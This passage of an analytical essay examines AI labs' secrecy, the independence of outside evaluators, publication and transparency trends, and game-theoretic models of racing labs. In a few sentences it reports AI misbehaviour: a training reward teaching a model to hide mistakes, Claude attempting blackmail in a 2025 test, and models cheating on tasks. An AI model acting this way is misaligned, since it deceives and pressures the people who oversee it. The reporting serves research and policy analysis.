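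Company blog posts can disclose more than papers or system cards, because they sometimes include figures on the company's own operations. OpenAI, for example, has published estimates of how much research its agents complete. Universities have no comparable records, and labs in the 2010s had no such agents. But OpenAI picks the tasks, defines success and decides whether to repeat the measurement. Nobody outside the company can rerun the count, which is a bigger limitation than the lack of peer review. Labs in the 2010s often posted papers without peer review, but readers could still rerun many of the experiments.

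### Who decides what outside evaluators publish

Outside evaluators could solve part of this problem by examining a lab's evidence and reporting what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies were planning embedded evaluation, in which the evaluator's staff work inside the lab.

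Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would pay for the work itself, even though it said pooled or government funding would be better. There were no agreed standards for such evaluations.

Anthropic and OpenAI privately asked for more control over evaluators than their public statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one lab from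 working at another at the same time.

A third person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said that good faith alone can't solve the problem, because the information needed to judge a risk is often what a lab most wants to protect. Suppose an evaluator finds that one kind of training reward teaches a model to hide its mistakes. Outside experts can't assess the finding without a description of the reward, and a rival could use that description to improve its own training.

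*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large.

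The report relies on anonymous sources, but the replies confirm much of it. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary.

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

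Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with access similar to that of its own risk teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the terms for one of them, the safety organisation Apollo Research.

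| Arrangement | What the lab can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|
| Four companies and METR, Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public evidence that a company does not approve |
| Anthropic and new evaluators, October 2026 | Potentially anything, because Anthropic has to approve the report |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Material in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them |
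| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |

Apollo's terms include some useful protections. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee told it.

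When METR assessed Anthropic's research progress in October, it was free to publish its conclusion but not the reasons for it. Evaluators also have an incentive to be tactful, since the labs choose whom to invite back. Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but thought the access they received fell well short of that promise.

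### Safety research that stays private

Secrecy is hardest to defend when a lab has found a way to make AI safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts from current and former staff at three labs. These accounts establish that labs withhold some safety research. The essay's explanations for why they do so are much less certain, and it describes parts of its argument as speculative.

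OpenAI's current and former staff have given differing accounts of how much of its safety work it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. However, Steven Adler, another former employee, had in several projects met resistance to publishing on existential risk. Gao also warned that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did.

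One Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another said more recently that staff were generally very free to publish, but often weighed how useful a paper would be against the time it would take to write.

Labs probably keep much of their work private because they lack the time to publish it. Good papers take weeks to write, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. Some secrecy also protects the public. If researchers find a reliable way to make a released model give weapons advice, publishing the details would help people who want that advice. Some researchers also worry that a model could learn to misbehave from training data that describes misbehaving models.

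Labs may also withhold safety research for commercial reasons. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful, so a lab may keep the method secret to give its product an advantage. A lab might also hide a safety method it considers too expensive to use, because outsiders would ask why it hadn't adopted the method. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish about a problem without also offering a solution.

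A lab that publishes bad news about its model can also get bad publicity that its competitors avoid. When Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test, many headlines presented this as a fault of Claude in particular. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in models from other companies, which had avoided the first round of publicity.

If one lab keeps a safety method private, other labs may release models that the method would have made safer. Several teams may also spend months on a problem that one of them has already solved, while academics have to guess what the labs are working on. The essay mentions one possible benefit of secrecy, that a company that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to hire its own safety researchers. This benefit seems small by comparison, since a careless company might not hire anyone.

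Publishing a safety method can backfire when the method also improves products. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to tune GPT-4, partly to make AI follow people's intentions. It also turned language models into popular chatbots and helped finance the race to build bigger models. Before publishing such a method, a lab has to weigh how much safer it would make rivals' models against how much it would speed up their progress, and the lab has a financial interest in withholding it.

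Labs can also share findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement's public description does not appear to cover methods for dealing with them. Other industries give some reason to doubt how much companies will share voluntarily. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, interviewees regarded safety knowledge about self-driving cars as a competitive advantage. A database of crashes is commercially valuable because it shows a company which situations its cars need to handle better.

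### Public proofs from private models

Labs are much more willing to publish scientific results that their models produce. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media. *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (Hammersley, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it using Claude Fable 5 and that mathematicians confirmed it and wrote about it within a day.

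The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Their Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or shrink space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can always reverse the formulas. Alpöge gave three short formulas whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but they turn both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1/4, 0, 0), so they can't be reversed. Anyone can check this with an online calculator, without knowing anything about the model that helped to find the formulas.

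In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated mathematical results, including some that need long proofs. On 6 October it released hundreds of results. One of them, discussed in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, also with a Lean version. Its models had found the proof eight days earlier, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

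The models stayed private. Mathematicians could read, check and build on the proofs as they could with an ordinary paper, and the Lean files were easier to trust than most papers. But the releases were closed as AI research, because readers could not run the model again, see how many other problems it had failed to solve, or learn how OpenAI had trained it.

Publishing a theorem but withholding the model behind it suits a company that sells models. A theorem gives a rival almost no help in training a model, but it shows customers and possible recruits what the lab can do. The lab also gives up little by sharing it, whereas releasing the model would let outside mathematicians try it on their own problems and other companies study its outputs. Hammersley points out that staff with access to unreleased models have a significant advantage over everyone else. He also notes that private companies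 have done important research before, most obviously at Bell Labs. Mathematicians elsewhere, however, had much the same tools as those at Bell Labs.

### Whether an advocate of openness stays open

Yann LeCun argued for years at Facebook that companies should publish their research, and AMI Labs gave him the chance to run a lab on that principle. When AMI raised its first money in 2026, it said it would publish papers and release code. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, uses AMI as its main example of secrecy among companies that build world models. If the summary is right, AMI was keeping much of its work secret by September.

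That is weak evidence. ClawBeat is guessing about what AMI might be hiding, such as new architectures and training methods. A young company may have little finished work to publish, and it can keep its products and customers confidential while still publishing its science.

But secrecy would fit LeCun's earlier reasoning, which depended on Facebook having services that rivals couldn't copy. AMI has none, so a larger company that copied its best idea could probably train a bigger model and sell it first. However, AMI still has to recruit scientists who want to talk about their work. A fairer test will come when AMI has a system worth copying and must decide whether to publish enough for others to build it.

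## Has open publication measurably declined?

Company rules and staff complaints show that frontier labs meant to publish less. Measurements clearly show that developers of the most capable models now disclose less about how they build them. It is much less clear whether the labs publish fewer research papers, partly because several of the best counts stop in 2022 or 2023, just as the new rules took effect.

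### Papers from AI start-ups

In July 2026, Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues posted a preprint on papers by AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. They covered all 317 that had existed between 1998 and 2025. According to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a paper qualified only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author. These positions usually go to people who made a substantial contribution. The team found 2,077 qualifying journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints.

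More than half of the companies had no qualifying paper. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers, though this partly reflects how many people at a company of that size have jobs that never involve writing papers.

In 2015, Ioannidis was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing company later exposed as fraudulent, had published almost no peer-reviewed research. He now finds it contradictory that companies which say they are transforming science leave so little scientific record. The comparison with Theranos is limited, since anyone can try a chatbot and judge its answers. But using a chatbot reveals little about how much energy it took to train or how safe it is, and other researchers said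 the lack of publications makes both harder to assess.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected that the study left out blog posts and technical reports. Peer review can take months or years, so many AI companies announce their work in these forms instead, sometimes with code or data. Ghosh thinks the place of publication matters less than whether a company releases enough for others to check its results and build on them. By that standard, adding the missing documents to the count wouldn't help much, because OpenAI's GPT-4 report would count the same as one that came with the weights and the data.

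Another limitation is that the study covers only unicorns, which leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The start-ups in the study wrote about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025, while Stanford HAI attributes 11.5% of AI papers in 2024 to industry. The two figures use different years and methods, but a gap this large suggests that nearly all industry papers come from companies outside the study.

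These results show how much the start-ups have published, but not whether they publish less than they used to, since a company with no papers may never have published any. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, wasn't surprised by the findings, because AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical advances, whereas drug companies can publish discoveries that patents protect.

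### Papers at conferences

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They counted a paper as industry-funded if it acknowledged money from a company. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

This decline, from 11% of the conferences' papers in 2020 to 9% in 2022, began two years before ChatGPT, and the data end in the year it launched, so the rivalry that followed can't have caused it. The number of papers may not have fallen. If the conferences published 22% more papers in 2022 than in 2020, 9% of the 2022 total would be about as many papers as 11% of the 2020 total.

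Funding acknowledgements also miss most papers by company employees. A Google employee may see no reason to thank Google for funding a paper. In 2020, 11% of papers in this study acknowledged industry funding, while 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author, according to a count that Brookings published. The ten conferences in the study also leave out NeurIPS, because the study's database did not cover that conference.

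Although the share of industry-funded papers fell, other researchers cited them more. Gnewuch and Ruas measured this with a ratio:

citation preference = citations a group received ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

The ratio is a group's share of citations divided by its share of papers. If industry funded 10% of the papers and those papers received 15% of the citations, the ratio would be 1.5. The ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021, meaning that they received more than their proportional share of citations.

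The study also reports that 12% of recent industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of unfunded papers. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, where the h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. This method favours small groups, because doubling the number of papers with the same spread of citations less than doubles the h5-index, and industry's group was by far the smallest. Median citation counts are a safer comparison, and they still favour industry: 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for unfunded ones.

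Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving from conferences to their own websites and preprints, which are cheaper and faster, and that they no longer needed conferences to get attention. Cost-cutting may also have contributed. If companies mainly changed where they published, they could have made as much research public as before.

Collaboration between companies and universities followed a similar path. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted authors' employers from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. The share of papers with authors from both sectors changed little until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Using the PDFs avoids the gaps in publishers' databases, but two conferences are a narrow sample. They are also a poor guide to the American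 frontier labs, since Google took part in 57 joint papers, while Microsoft's research lab in Asia and the Chinese company Alibaba each took part in more than 500.

### Total output and the most cited papers

Researchers across the field are publishing more than ever. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, up 6.3% from 2023. University researchers wrote 68% of the 2024 papers, so the total could keep rising even if every frontier lab stopped publishing.

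Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, industry produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Among the paper counts, this drop is the strongest sign that companies published fewer important papers after ChatGPT. It also fits Google's rules, since a paper that explains how to build a better model is likely both to attract citations and to help a competitor.

But the drop is probably smaller than it looks. Google had seven papers in the 2024 list and Microsoft had five, but the total for industry was only six, so that count must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Some of the fall could come from companies writing their best papers jointly, although the trend at AAAI and IJCAI ran the other way until 2023. Papers from 2024 have also had less time to collect citations, so the list may still change.

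### What companies write about

A company can also publish steadily while avoiding certain subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities.

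The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to follow people's intentions. They paid less attention to problems that appear once people use it, such as bias. The study found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, copyright, and features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

Companies have the best evidence on these subjects because they can see how people use their products, but an unwelcome finding could lead to a lawsuit or suggest that a profitable feature does harm. The pattern doesn't prove that companies suppressed anything. A topic can also be missing because nobody studied it, and outsiders can't tell from the gap alone which happened.

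### How a paper count can hide growing secrecy

Suppose a lab's most important work is on new methods for building models, and it also publishes papers on other subjects, such as medicine, benchmarks and software tools. The invented figures below compare two years.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Important methods developed | 20 | 50 |
| Important methods published | 16 | 10 |
| Other papers | 84 | 190 |
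| Total papers | 100 | 200 |
| Share of important methods published | 80% | 20% |

The lab went from publishing four-fifths of its important methods to publishing one-fifth, even though it doubled its output of papers. Counting papers would therefore give the false impression that it had become more open.

The share in the last row is almost impossible to measure from published work, because outsiders can count a lab's papers but only the lab knows how many important methods it developed. Citations help a little by showing which published papers mattered, but nobody can cite a method that a lab has kept secret. A publication embargo is nearly as hard to detect, because a delayed paper still adds one to the count, perhaps in the following year.

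The problem occurs in practice. Ahmed's study of American companies, discussed in the first section, found that those recruiting hardest published more papers while holding some research back. Measuring disclosure therefore requires identifying what outsiders would want to know about a model and then checking whether the company has told them.

### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes that approach. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The index's researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, with one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about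 misuse.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Two team members answered each question independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. Their replies raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company that puts effort into replying can expect a better score.

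Every question is worth one point, so releasing a model's weights earns a company no more than stating how much compute it used in training, or naming the web crawler that collects its training data and explaining how sites can opt out. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had all released the weights of the models assessed and still scored below average, although many academics would find those weights more useful than a dozen other disclosures.

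### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40.69 in 2025. The index itself changed a great deal in 2025, so the fall does not mean that companies disclosed a third less.

Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the remaining 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

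The team also changed how it collected information. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that, by taking part, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them, almost the same as in 2025. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Some of the companies scored for the first time had low scores, including xAI with 14 points.

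New companies can't explain why scores fell at companies that the index had covered before. These six lost points:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 | Index team |
| Meta | −29 | Meta |
| OpenAI | −14 | OpenAI |
| Google | −6 | Google |
| Anthropic | −5 | Index team |
| Amazon | −2 | Amazon |

The harder questions could easily account for the small losses at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Mistral's fall is difficult to interpret because it stopped sending a report, though that was also a choice to disclose less. Meta's fall is stronger evidence of reduced disclosure, because Meta took part in both years and still lost about half its score. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, so it was possible to do well on the new questions.

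The team approached 23 companies, four more than the year before, but half as many agreed to report. Some declined for ordinary reasons. One said its staff were too busy, and another didn't consider itself an AI developer. But companies that had completed the same kind of report a year earlier knew how much work it involved.

### What companies still disclose

The scores on individual topics are more informative than the average. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, said how much compute they had used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

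Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, and such tests also help sell the models. Only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and none said how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

The risk of copyright claims also discourages companies from describing their training data, so rivalry isn't the only possible reason for these gaps. Commercial markets may also reward disclosure. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask how a supplier built a model before they rely on it.

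Stanford HAI found a similar pattern in Epoch AI's list of notable models. In 2020, about as many developers released their training code as withheld it. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models came out without training code, and only four had fully open-source code. Many developers still released weights, so outsiders could often run a model but not see how its developer had trained it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the length of training for several of the models that used the most resources. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while estimates of training compute have kept rising. The labs most likely to have built larger models have stopped reporting their size, so the reported counts are not reliable evidence that models stopped growing.

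The most convincing comparisons track the same fact at the same company, because changes in the questions asked can't explain them. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but gave no figure for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported to the transparency index how much compute and energy it had used in training, but in 2025 it reported neither. Together with the missing code and parameter counts, these cases show that disclosure about leading models has declined. No paper count yet shows as clearly that the labs' total research output has fallen.

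## Why might rival labs take more risk than they want?

A lab can protect its lead by publishing less. It can also spend less time making its models safe, which could harm the lab as well as everyone else. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange as an example of a problem in game theory, in which companies that would all prefer to be careful may still end up racing.

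### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

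A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies, whose enmity may come from losing the profit rather than from hatred.

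Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − d, so its expected payoff from winning is just under s − d. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the runner-up. It therefore has no reason to overtake if

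s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, that limit rises to 0.6. The runner-up could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but staying behind gives it half of the leader's 0.6, which is 0.3. If the leader chose 0.7, the runner-up could win with safety of just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by staying behind.

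When e = 0.5, both teams would gain from an agreement to be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5. When e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to sign. Giving a lab a stake in its rival's success would lower e. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose less if Anthropic won than a rival with no shares would.

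### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than haste. At µ = 10, for example, a team with the maximum capability could be completely safe and still beat any team below 9 that took no precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, µ and e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
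|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, µ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but the paper's summary, that more information means more danger, is too simple. When haste matters a lot and there is little enmity between teams, it is safer for them to know every team's capability than only their own. When skill matters more, it is safer for them to know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a risky winner is likely only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close.

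Adding teams usually increases the risk, because the top two are likely to be closer together in capability. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety in determining who wins (µ is large), adding teams lowers the risk because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak.

The highest score always wins in this model, whereas real research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a two-player version in which states compete over military technology. They found that the race is safer when rivals know each other's positions than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the added danger from rivals who learn that they are close.

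A longer lead always makes the winner safer in the original model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win while being very safe. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model reduces risk only when enmity is low, and increases it when enmity is high. One plausible reason is that a developer that is far behind will gamble out of desperation.

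### How selling AI differs from the race

A commercial market rarely has one winner. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell frontier models, and the lead has changed hands within months. A lab that comes second can still earn billions, which should lower e. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. But a lab might expect the first company with AI that can improve itself to stay ahead permanently. That lab would behave as if there were one winner, even if its expectation were wrong.

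Companies also compete repeatedly, so customers can punish a careless one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in which two developers share each round's income in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions is faster, but if customers find out, it earns nothing that round. Suppose skipping precautions doubles its speed. Against a careful rival, it would earn two-thirds of the round's income if undetected, instead of half, so skipping them lowers its expected income for the round once the chance of being found out exceeds 25%. The prize for finishing first could still make the risk worthwhile.

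Precautions can also help a lab compete, since training that makes a model more reliable can make it easier to sell. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, so that the score is c − s/2. The leader can then choose twice as much safety, 0.6 instead of 0.3 in the example with e = 1.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how a lab's business customers can give it an incentive to invest in safety. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations loses money or reputation, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The lab may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes.

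Customers are a weaker check on dangers they can't see or that mainly affect other people. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge. Liability law could help by making companies pay for the harm, but only up to what they own. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, other people bear at least 90% of the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets and liability therefore control ordinary product accidents better than catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, but the limit on what a bankrupt company can pay doesn't depend on that proposal.

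One weakness of the original model is that it treats lost speed as the only drawback of precautions, so a lab without rivals would choose complete safety. Real precautions also cost money, so even a monopoly could take too much risk if it didn't have to pay for all the harm it caused.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, treat careful development as a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They note that drug companies also want to be first to market, yet don't usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the consequences of failures.

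Take a lab with one rival. Its payoff is 8 if both are careful, 1 if it alone is careful and 4 if neither is. Let x be its payoff if it is careless while its rival is careful, and let p be its estimate of the probability that the rival will be careful. Being careful pays if

8p + 1(1 − p) > xp + 4(1 − p).

If a lab's payoff for cutting corners while its rival is careful (x) is 9, it will cut corners however much it trusts the rival. If a fine reduces x to 7, the lab will be careful when it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful (p) is above 75%. If the fine reduces x to 5, p only has to be above 50%. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each of which changes a different part of this calculation.

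| Condition | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The lab expects its rival to cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are careful | 8 rises |
| Low exposure | A lab loses less if it alone is careful | 1 rises |
| Low advantage | A lab gains less by exploiting a careful rival | x falls |
| Shared downside | Both lose more when neither is careful | 4 falls |

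"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) suggests four ways to make labs more likely to cooperate on safety: correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks, working together on shared research problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. The labs could still compete on everything else.

Repeated dealings help labs cooperate because each can answer a rival's carelessness with its own, so each has something to lose by cheating. If AI progressed so quickly that one advance decided everything, labs would have no later chance to retaliate. Cooperation also requires labs to know what their rivals are doing, and precautions are hard to observe. The US nuclear power industry has its own body to inspect plants, which is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Askell and colleagues suggest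 this may be because a government regulator can back the nuclear body with penalties.

### Whether one lab can slow the others

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. If there are enough firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer in a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

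UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, when labs are evenly matched and one slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what they would have without it. If the prize is small, they speed up.

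Gan also calculates the effect of a large slowdown by one lab. At the start, three labs each put half their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops, the others reduce their research share to 35% and the probability falls to 57%. A rule that slowed all three equally would reduce the probability to 6%, but the period of rapid progress would last 69 months instead of 18.

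These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed. If the initial risk is 25%, competition for the prize accounts for 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. These shares are averages of two methods of calculation. The rest of the difference arises because each lab considers only part of the danger it creates for all the labs.

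Danger can also make companies slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk from getting ahead of safety research is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If the risk is high, the firms hold back even without regulation, and in between either outcome is possible. This restraint requires firms to recognise the danger, and it is harder to sustain when they can hide their progress.

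In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing. Secrecy has a different effect in the newer model because firms can reward restraint they observe. But Fudenberg and Koh found in their July paper that more transparency can also undermine restraint. When firms trust each other only moderately, quicker detection can tempt each one to wait for its rival to stop first.

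Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Even a short delay before publishing would give a lab a head start. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The labs of the 2010s published a lot but held some research back, so they never met this condition.

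Publishing only warnings may spur competitors to speed up, because a lab that reports a dangerous capability also reveals that it has made progress (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). The most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so in Ding's model they withhold warnings more often than other labs.

### What evidence would test the models

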